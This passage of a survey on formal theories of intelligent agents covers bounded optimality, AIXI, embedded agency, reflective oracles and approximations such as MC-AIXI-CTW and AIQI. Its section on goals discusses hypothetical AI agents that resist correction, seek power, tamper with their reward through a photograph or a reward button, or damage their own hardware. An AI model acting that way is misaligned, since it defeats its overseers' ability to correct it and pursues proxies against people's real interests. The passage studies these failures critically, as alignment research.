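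The tolerance lets one program handle many different deadlines. The program runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, until time runs out. On a machine four times faster, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline. Four times is enough because the first method designed for at least the actual deadline takes less than twice that long, and running all the earlier methods at most doubles the total.

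### Is the best program a useful ideal?

A finite set of programs must have a best member, but knowing this does not tell a designer how to find it. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the designer has many kinds of program to consider. Russell proposes starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve the problem, and working up from there.

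Learning can also do part of the search for a good program. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned method is within ε of the best method with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most δ, the program built from these methods is within ε + 2δ of the best program. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The result holds with high probability, but only for programs that run a series of separate methods on unconnected tasks. They leave open how the idea applies to an agent that changes its own program as it learns.

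A second difficulty is that the ideal depends on which machine and environments are chosen. Russell and Subramanian intend it to depend on the machine, since advice that ignores the hardware may be useless to someone who has to work with that hardware. They speculate that asymptotically good designs will stay much the same across a fairly wide range of machines, provided the machines are neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute the perfect decision in time.

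What counts as the machine is not always obvious. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers agents that consist of a language model and a harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and calls. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can need asymptotically different numbers of model calls. An analyst who treats only the model as the machine will look for the best harness, while one who includes the harness in the machine will accept its inefficiency as a fixed limit. The difference in calls grows with the size of the task, so ignoring constant factors does not remove it.

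The choice of environments matters just as much. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) restates Russell's definition for a set of environments with a probability distribution over them. If that distribution is AIXI's universal prior, the ideal depends on a reference machine as well as a physical one. If the class of environments is narrow, the best program may be a specialist that performs badly elsewhere. Anyone who uses bounded optimality to define intelligence therefore has to specify the environments and justify the choice.

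Another complaint, that the definition merely restates the design problem, seems fair, since engineers were already trying to write the best program for the machine they had. Being told to do as well as possible does not help them decide when to run one method and when to run several. Russell and Subramanian's theorems do help with that decision, although only for very simple agents. The two reply that when a theorem identifies a bounded-optimal program, engineers can run that program and get good behaviour in practice. They also believe, though they call this unproven, that programs designed for calculative rationality and then sped up may be poor starting points.

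### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to study people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observed behaviour. To narrow the possibilities, the researcher makes assumptions about the mind's goals, environment and computing limits, then derives the mechanism that best achieves those goals within those limits. This mechanism serves as a model of human thinking. Earlier psychologists had explained errors of judgement by listing mental shortcuts, but the list grew so long that it was often hard to predict which one people would use in a new situation.

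*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of computation, a central quantity in this work, as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. In the taxi example, once the rule has given its answer, search would improve the decision by 0.15 and cost 0.24. The value of searching is therefore −0.09, so the program should stop. On the faster machine the cost falls to 0.06, so the value is +0.09 and the program should continue. Russell had already used this kind of reasoning to control search in game-playing programs. Real systems have to estimate the value with little computation, since calculating it exactly would bring back the problem with metalevel rationality.

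Resource-rational analysis offers a way to test the theory against human behaviour. Some apparent mistakes turn out to be what a well-designed program would do on human hardware. But Russell notes that such results require the researcher to "make enough assumptions", and someone who decided how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing the data could make almost any error look optimal. The explanation is convincing only if independent evidence supports those estimates. Lieder and Griffiths propose combining the assumption of rationality with psychologists' measurements of the mind's elementary operations.

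Researchers now apply the same standard to AI systems. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging an AI agent's decisions in light of the information, time and resources it had when it made them. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can divide a limited computing budget among several problems, and finds that they struggle to do so even when they can solve each problem on its own.

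## A shared statement of the problem: agent, world and goal

Most studies in AI answer a narrow question, such as how a robot can grasp a cup or how a program can learn a game from fewer examples. Advocates of universal artificial intelligence argue that researchers can judge the value of such results only against a broader goal, and that a foundational theory supplies both the goal and a language for discussing it. They cite as precedents Turing machines in computer science, set theory in mathematics and game theory in economics.

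Turing machines are the hardest precedent to match. In the 1930s mathematicians defined computation in several ways, then proved that the definitions cover the same functions, so researchers could adopt any of them. No such proof connects the ideals of agency. AIXI and the bounded-optimal program for a laptop behave differently, so a researcher has to choose between them. Set theory is an easier precedent to match, since most mathematicians accept it as a foundation but rarely use it in their daily work. Game theory may be the closest parallel, because economists describe auctions in terms of players, strategies and payoffs even when they doubt that the bidders are fully rational.

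In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) explains that stating the problem requires deciding what counts as an environment, how to score an agent in each one, and how much weight each environment has in the total. Solomonoff and Hutter both count every computable environment and give simpler ones more weight, but they score agents differently. In Solomonoff's problem, a predictor loses one bit if it gave the next symbol a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. In Hutter's problem, an agent's score is the reward it collects.

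Soares wrote this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. He was criticising AIXI as a model of real agents, and he could say exactly which of Hutter's choices to reject. This is some evidence that the formulation helps people disagree productively.

### Histories instead of states

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward, already has a common vocabulary. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter observe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that many leading algorithms assume the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. In such a process, the agent can see which state the world is in, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. "Ergodic" means, roughly, that the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is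 permanent. Researchers usually also assume that there are finitely many states and the probabilities never change.

None of these assumptions holds for a commuter. Suppose a notice on Monday says that the bus will skip the commuter's stop on Friday. On Friday the stop looks the same as on any other morning, so the notice cannot affect a rule based only on the present view, but it can affect a policy defined over histories, which include what the commuter saw on Monday.

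Histories can also describe a world that changes. Suppose the bus is punctual on 90% of the first 100 days, after which roadworks reduce this to 40%. With the utilities used earlier (7 for a punctual bus, 5 for a late one and 6.5 for cycling), the bus is better only if it is punctual more than 75% of the time. A commuter who averages the whole record will keep taking the bus for about 43 days after the roadworks begin. Another commuter might also consider the hypothesis that the bus's punctuality changed on day 100. If that hypothesis takes 20 extra bits to describe, it starts out about a million times less probable than "always 90%". But each day of roadworks roughly doubles its probability relative to "always 90%", on average, so it catches up in about 19 days.

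Some mistakes are irreversible. A serious crash could end the commuter's cycling for good, much as the wrong first action leads to Hutter's "hell". An ergodic model excludes such cases by assumption.

The history formulation adds limited generality, because researchers in reinforcement learning also use partially observable models, which allow for hidden states. A theorist can also turn any history-based environment into a Markov process by treating the entire history as the state. But no state would then recur, so an algorithm that learns by returning to the same states would learn nothing. The history formulation drops all the convenient assumptions, and theorists lose the guarantees that depended on them. For example, an agent in a finite ergodic process can try everything and eventually do as well as one that knew the process from the start, but no agent can do this in every computable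 environment.

### Goals as rewards

Universal artificial intelligence and ordinary reinforcement learning both assume that a designer can express a goal as reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. The assumption is attractive because almost any task fits it. A designer can give a chess program 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, or give a delivery robot 1 for each parcel it delivers and subtract 5 for each one it breaks.

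Mathematicians have identified conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented as a discounted sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter point out that these results typically rely on Markov assumptions, which do not hold in the history-based setting. So the formal support for the reward hypothesis does not automatically carry over to the wider class of problems AIXI is meant to cover.

Stuart Russell, who proposed bounded optimality, objects to any fixed objective on more practical grounds. Designers leave out things that people care about, and a machine that is good at pursuing the stated objective may sacrifice whatever they omitted. An assistant whose only objective is to cut a commuter's travel costs might cancel the bus pass and leave the commuter to walk to work in January. If the assistant is certain that its objective is right, it also has no reason to accept correction,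 because being corrected would lower its expected score. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, report that even a rare difference between an agent's reward and its designers' true utility can lead to very bad outcomes. Russell also co-wrote that paper, so he and Hutter, who proposed AIXI, agree at least on this danger.

Russell's alternative is the assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but the machine does not know what that is. It starts by assigning a probability to each possible goal, then updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. A reward from the person is therefore evidence about the goal, not the goal itself. The machine would have no motive to press its own reward button, because it would learn nothing about what the person wants by doing so.

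Suppose the assistant can swap the bus pass for a bicycle. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the commuter would value the swap at 10, and a 20% chance that the commuter would value it at −20. Swapping without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant asks first and swaps only if the commuter agrees, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The assistant should therefore ask, as long as the commuter's answers are reliable and asking itself reduces the value by less than 4. An assistant that was certain the swap was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking.

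The proviso about reliable answers is the weak point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with an assistance game played with a toddler. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have definite goals, or may want something that makes no sense to an adult. The toddler may also seem to want almost anything, depending on which questions the adult chooses. A machine much more capable than its user could be in the adult's position. To infer what the user wants, it needs a theory of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and the assistance game does not provide one.

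### From rewards to utility functions

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to a much wider class of goals. One motive was the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose. Another was that developers now train the leading AI systems mainly to predict text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part. In the extended theory, a utility function assigns a number to every complete history, including histories that end, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. The utility function can be the discounted sum of rewards, but it could also be a measure of how much the agent has learned, so the environment no longer has to supply rewards.

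Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time of the press. Pressing at time 2 earns 0.5, and pressing at time 100 earns 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so events far enough in the future can make only a very small difference to utility. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

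This extension allows more goals to be stated, but it does not answer an objection that Soares had raised ten years earlier. People usually care about what happens in the world, and a history contains only what the agent did and observed. An agent that earns reward for seeing smiling faces could hold a photograph in front of its camera. Soares gives the example of an agent whose goal is to create diamond, scored by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To apply this score, someone has to find the atoms in whatever program the agent uses to model the world, and that program might describe quantum fields and have no separate entry for atoms. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification. A utility function over histories can reward evidence of diamonds, but it must give the same score to two worlds that produce the same history, even if only one of them contains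 diamonds.

"Goal" is the least settled of the three terms in the shared statement. With rewards, utility functions and assistance games alike, the agent should maximise an expected value, but the three approaches differ in where that value comes from and who knows it.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is connected to its environment only by the percepts it receives and the actions it sends. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same materials, and can change it or be changed by it. Like every robot and every person, Emmy is an embedded agent, which means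 she is physically part of the world she reasons about.

AIXI is like Alexei because each later maximum in its formula assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action. Critics illustrate the danger with the anvil problem, in which AIXI controls a robot and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can consider a program that prints zero reward forever after the anvil falls. But it cannot reach this prediction by reasoning that the computer produces its choices, because in all its hypotheses the actions come from outside the world.

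The same assumption causes trouble with self-modification. Suppose a trader will exchange goods worth $100 for goods worth $1, but only after reading the robot's program and finding a commitment to hand the goods over. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, can choose what the robot does but cannot rewrite the program that makes the choices, so it could never get this deal, however long it practised.

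Soares's Heating Up game is a less artificial case. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize easily, or run a very intensive computation that opens the box and yields all ten. A thermometer destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action itself. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the action, so it cannot represent the game.

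Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that the example is weaker than it looks. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, those computations are among its actions, and it will learn that some of them produce heat. If it does not control them, the test is unfair. The first point works only because Wyeth moves the boundary between agent and environment, which Hutter takes as given. Moving it may be reasonable for an engineer, who then needs some account of where to put it.

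Wyeth describes a more damaging case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory, making it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter propose a variant that recalculates what it would have done at every earlier step. When these actions differ from what it sees its body doing, the variant can learn that something in the environment interferes with its actions. If engineers first tampered harmlessly with its hardware, it might infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. This addresses the anvil problem without giving the agent a full model of itself.

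### Why AIXI cannot expect to meet another AIXI

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a computer program, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. Two AIXIs playing a repeated game would each model the other as something simpler.

Limits on computing power do not remove the problem. Soares considers a predictor that examines only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Running all those programs takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains it also needs more than t steps per turn. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world that contains it.

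Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives some positive probability to what is really going on. Without it, Bayesian learning guarantees only that the agent predicts nearly as well as any hypothesis on its list. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the agent's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most about 10 bits. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent's beliefs may still swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be badly wrong. Existing proofs that AIXI acts well all require a grain of truth.

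Adding the other agent's policy to the list does not help. Suppose Ann lists the policies she thinks Bob might follow and works out her best policy against them. If Bob adds Ann's policy to his own list, his best policy may change to one that Ann has not considered. When Ann adds that policy to her list, her best policy may change too. They need a list that already contains the best policies for agents who use it.

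### Reflective oracles and self-predicting agents

Researchers at MIRI found such a list in 2015 using a device called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can settle. An ordinary oracle can answer questions only about programs that do not use it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, and avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

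Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong, because the program prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. In this borderline case, the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. Every such question has a consistent set of answers of this kind.

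A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can include other agents of its own type among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Wyeth and Hutter note that one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program that makes random choices can approximate this agent more and more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

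Another way to put the agent back into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole history. Even in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action, there is a sequence of actions for which the method's predictions never converge to the correct ones. The proof uses a worst-case sequence, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose those actions itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. Critics had usually assumed that the direct version would fail, and the theorem shows that they were partly right.

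In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, a self-predicting agent that keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. At Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues built on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", single programs that each describe both the agent and everything around it. They prove that some prior over universes, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor, can make consistent predictions about agents that use it themselves. The agents thus avoid an endless regress of predictions about one another's predictions.

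This repair also changes what the agent should do. If two agents each need a 1,000-bit program, describing a universe with two different agents takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The universal prior therefore gives much more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other, so the agent's own choice becomes evidence about what others will do.

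The effect is clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will always defect, because defecting gains at least 1 whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues regard cooperation as the rational choice here. Many decision theorists disagree, since the agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate. Adopting this version of the shared statement therefore means taking a side in an old philosophical dispute.

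### What the repairs leave out

An agent that predicts its own actions may reject a good plan because it doubts it will carry the plan out. Wyeth describes an agent that would like to reach a nearby island and swims very well. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. The agent will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim once it is in the water. If it starts out doubting this, it never jumps, so it never learns whether it would have swum. AIXI avoids this problem by assuming that it will carry out its plans, but the same assumption leads the robot back into the radioactive room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself does almost as well as possible, but later marked the proof as broken.

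Self-knowledge creates a related puzzle. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 may be certain it will take the $5. To calculate what it would get by taking the $10, it must divide by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. Wyeth replies that an agent whose prior is built with a reflective oracle never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero. This avoids the division by zero, but it does not guarantee a sensible estimate for an action the agent considers almost impossible.

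The largest omission is computing power. Meulemans and colleagues point out that extra reasoning would be redundant for their ideal agent because its predictions are already perfect. For a real agent, deciding what to reason about is much of the problem. Wyeth now accepts that the theory of AIXI cannot directly address this, and observes that a complete theory of embedded agents would have to identify something like the best program for a given physical machine, which is Russell's idea of bounded optimality.

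Orseau and Ring went furthest towards full embedding in 2012. In the most extreme version of their theory, the agent is a collection of bits that the environment computes and can overwrite at any time. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. Soares adds that theorists who use it must supply a probability distribution that already expresses their own beliefs about the environment. The more of the agent's physical situation a theory includes, the closer it seems to come to restating the engineer's original problem.

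### Who uses the shared vocabulary

Wyeth's series of essays *AIXI Agent foundations* is based on the thesis that AIXI theory should be a central paradigm for agent foundations, the field that studies the basic theory of agents with AI safety in mind. In 2025 Wyeth complained that most groups in the field instead build their own frameworks and mathematical tools, and that academic papers on AIXI are scarce. This complaint is evidence against the claim that researchers share a formulation of the problem.

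The separate frameworks often start from the gaps described above. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the infra-Bayesian framework, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that embedded agency is closely related to the problem of the true world being missing from the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian agents work with sets of probability distributions, so they need not assume that any single hypothesis is exactly right. Other researchers study logical uncertainty, which is doubt about the results of calculations an agent has not finished. Researchers outside agent foundations agree even less, and some, such as Pei Wang, begin from a different working definition of intelligence.

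Yet these groups can read and use one another's results. Researchers at MIRI invented reflective oracles partly to fix a defect in AIXI that they had stated in AIXI's own terms. A decade later, Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended the idea at Google. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter use mathematics from imprecise probability and thank Kosoy for discussions of it. Few people are involved in this exchange, and Hutter co-wrote much of the recent work, so it reveals little about AI research as a whole. Within agent foundations, researchers mainly use AIXI as a common starting point for stating precisely what they think is missing, and then often continue in their own formalisms.

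## Whether the ideal can guide the design of real systems

Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) recommends AIXI as the "gold standard" at which practical general-purpose programs should aim. The argument is that AIXI's formula specifies what an intelligent agent should compute, and therefore what engineers should approximate. The closer a program comes to the formula, the better it will perform. On this view, engineers should start from the formula and look for good approximations.

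A theory can guide design to different degrees:

- Recipe: engineers follow the theory's instructions and get a working system.
- Inspiration: a designer takes an idea from the theory and builds something that would otherwise have been different.
- Explanation after the fact: engineers find a method by other means, and theorists later show why it works.

An explanation can be valuable, but it is not evidence that the theory helped anyone design anything.

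### MC-AIXI-CTW

The clearest attempt to design a real system from AIXI is a program called MC-AIXI-CTW. Veness, Ng and colleagues built it to find out whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). AIXI learns through a sum over all programs and plans through alternating sums and maxima. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces each of these parts with an algorithm that an ordinary workstation can run.

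MC-AIXI-CTW uses prediction suffix trees as its hypotheses instead of programs. These trees predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. One tree might use none of the preceding bits, while another gives one probability after a 0 and a different one after a 1. Each branch keeps its own count of the zeros and ones that have followed. After a zeros and b ones, it gives a probability of (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) that the next bit is 1. For example, after four ones and no zeros, the probability is 4.5/5 = 0.9. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. A tree whose shape takes n bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−n).

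Suppose the agent sees a 0 followed by 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and its trees can look back at most one bit. The two possible trees, one with no memory and one that uses the last bit, each start with a weight of 1/2. The tree with no memory gives the last eight bits a probability of about 0.0011, while the tree with memory gives them about 0.075. Bayes' rule therefore raises the weight of the tree with memory to nearly 99%. That tree gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, the other gives 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.89.

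About 210 billion different trees use up to the last six bits, and the experiments allowed up to 96. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm widely used in data compression, computes the exact weighted average over all the trees without examining them one by one. It stores the counts for all of them in a single tree. For each new bit, it updates only the nodes on one path through that tree, which is seven nodes if the tree is six levels deep.

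Exact planning is also out of reach. On a small grid with four actions and two possible percepts, an agent that looks 12 steps ahead has to consider about 69 billion futures. MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of them by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programmers had already used successfully in Go. Before each action, it repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the present, it follows actions that look good so far or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a point outside the search tree.
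2. It adds that point to the tree.
3. It continues from there with random actions, drawing percepts from its own predictions, up to a fixed number of steps.
4. It adds up the predicted rewards and uses the total to revise its estimates for the actions along the path.

With unlimited samples, these estimates would converge to the values that exact planning would give from the same predictions. But unlike AIXI, the agent could not look far enough ahead to work out when exploring would increase its total reward, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random with a probability that fell over time.

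### The tests

Veness and colleagues first tried the agent on eight small problems. The last column of the table gives its score with a simpler planner, which compares the available actions by playing randomly after each one.

| Problem | Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find one of four cells without seeing anything | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
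| Cheese maze | Find cheese while seeing only the nearest walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then choose one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but listen while sitting and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Find one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
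| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock–paper–scissors | Exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In Kuhn poker, for example, no player in the agent's position can average more than 1/18, or about 0.056, against this opponent.

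Tree search never did worse than the simpler planner, but it did much better on only one problem, the extended tiger. Veness and colleagues suspect that their other problems depended more on accurate prediction than on planning several steps ahead. If so, the tests are little evidence of whether it helps to approximate AIXI's planning more closely.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other general learning agents on all eight problems. Active-LZ, which predicts with a method used in file compression, learned much more slowly. It could not run on noughts and crosses, because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a group when its members lead to different rewards. It performed well on most problems but ran too slowly for long experiments. Veness and colleagues wrote their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, so a better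 version might have narrowed the gap. U-Tree dates from 1996, before Hutter proposed AIXI, so its design was not based on the theory.

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with a 17 × 17 maze and about 10^60 possible states. The agent did not know the layout. In each cycle it received a 16-bit observation, with four bits for adjacent walls, four for ghosts in view, four for food in view, three for the smell of food and one for whether it had eaten a power pill. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

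Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because a suffix tree of limited depth cannot capture the patterns in them. Even a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels takes 80,000 bits at eight bits per pixel. Their argument that the agent eventually acts well also requires an environment that depends only on the last few cycles, never changes its rules and always lets the agent recover from mistakes. Hutter designed AIXI to work without these assumptions, but Veness and colleagues needed them once they replaced programs with models a computer could handle.

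AIXI did guide the design here, but only in very general terms. Following it, the designers combined a Bayesian predictor that favours simple hypotheses with a planner that looks ahead. The theory did not specify which predictor to use, and that choice determined what the agent could learn.

In feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter introduced in 2009, the agent learns to summarise its history as one of a small number of states, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to those states. A commuter, for example, might reduce months of experience to whether there is a notice about today's bus. Hutter proved in 2014 that every environment has a summary that allows nearly optimal behaviour. But Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the proof does not show how an agent can learn the summary, and that the results about learning summaries do not cover how to act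 on them.

### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

Large neural networks can represent far richer patterns than suffix trees, and developers pretrain language models on a task close to Solomonoff's. At each point in a large body of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gave probability p to the one that actually comes next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Developers adjust the network to reduce the average loss, called log-loss.

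Log-loss also measures the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor that uses about −log₂ p bits for an item to which the predictor gave probability p. If a model gives each of ten words a probability of 1/8, the words take up about 30 bits. A better predictor therefore produces a shorter file. Solomonoff's predictor would, on average, come within about K bits of the shortest possible encoding of data from any computable source, where K is the length of the source's program.

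Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. So the model's predictions worked for data very unlike most of its training data. These percentages leave out the size of the model, which has 70 billion parameters, so using it to compress a few pictures would save no space if the model had to be sent with them.

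Training a network to reduce log-loss can also make it predict as a Bayesian would. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the other half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for another. This prediction minimises the average log-loss, so a well-trained network will come close to it even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes little computation.

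Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the same idea to Solomonoff's prior in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated training data by running programs on universal Turing machines, simple computers that can run any program, and trained networks to predict the output. A perfect network would learn Solomonoff's own predictions if the random programs were suitably chosen and had no limits on length or running time, but the researchers had to limit both. They concluded that such data is valuable for training and can help networks learn general prediction strategies. This counts as inspiration, since few engineers would think of training a network on the output of random programs without knowing Solomonoff's theory.

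Ordinary pretraining is different because it uses text written by people. Genewein and colleagues argue that it can still be viewed as an approximation of universal compression, one that improves with scale. They think this gives some support to the idea that current methods can go a long way towards general intelligence. But they call the theoretical case incomplete and inconclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

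A predictor can be close to Solomonoff's on average and still be badly wrong in a particular environment. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a small error η in approximating the universal mixture can become an error of the order of η × 2^K in an environment whose shortest program has K bits. This happens in infinitely many environments. Such an environment has a weight of only about 2^(−K) in the mixture, so even a large error there barely affects the average. For a 30-bit program, the factor 2^K is about a billion, and any realistic description of the world is far longer than 30 bits.

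Language models may avoid this problem because their training text concentrates on subjects that people care about. If so, their success depends at least as much on the choice of data as on how closely they approximate a universal predictor. The training method did not depend on the theory either, since minimising log-loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which statisticians have used since the 1920s. The theory of universal prediction therefore mainly explains ordinary pretraining after the fact.

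### Replacing planning with prediction

AIXI plans from scratch after every percept, so it repeats much of the same work before each action. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero repeat less work because they train a network to predict the moves their search selects. Catt and colleagues observe that developers adopted this method for practical reasons, with little theory about when it leads to the best policy. They proposed Self-AIXI partly to provide that theory.

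For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would collect if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects itself to behave. It picks the action with the highest estimate, without having to search for the best sequence of future actions. The choice becomes new evidence about its own policy, which improves its later estimates.

Self-AIXI can get stuck avoiding a good action because it predicts that it will choose badly afterwards. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they have to assume that such cases do not persist. Specifically, the agent's shortfall relative to AIXI after any action it might take must not be much larger than its shortfall after the actions it does take. They also require the agent's list of possible policies to include its own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form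 (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this second requirement with a version of Self-AIXI based on a reflective oracle.

Kim and Lee remove the assumption about shortfalls by giving Self-AIXI a small, constant chance of acting at random. The swimmer would then sometimes jump in by chance, find that it does swim, and eventually start jumping in on purpose. Because the random actions never stop, the agent gets only within a chosen margin of the best possible value.

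Catt and colleagues also built a small version of Self-AIXI from context trees and Monte Carlo tree search. It outperformed a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, is also model-free, meaning that it doesn't use a model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free. A model-free commuter could learn that taking the bus on wet Mondays usually turns out well, without learning to predict anything about buses. AIQI's hypotheses predict only its return, the discounted reward over the next H steps, from its history and the action it is considering. It picks the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally chooses at random.

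The return for an action is not known until H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. Each predicts the return for every Nth action, so by each turn the returns from all its earlier turns are known.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can eventually get and stay within any chosen margin of the best possible value, in every environment in its class. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of returns from its own behaviour. A reflective oracle can meet this condition. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have the same guarantee in general environments for margins below 1/4.

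AIQI has a weakness that AIXI lacks when it learns from a record of someone else's actions. Suppose a safe opening in a game always earns 0.3, while a risky one earns 1 if the player follows it with the right moves and 0 otherwise. If the recorded player got those moves right only 15% of the time, AIQI will learn that the risky opening is worth 0.15 and avoid it. AIXI could learn the rules from the same record and play the risky opening correctly. This difference matters to designers who want an agent to improve on the people whose behaviour it learned from.

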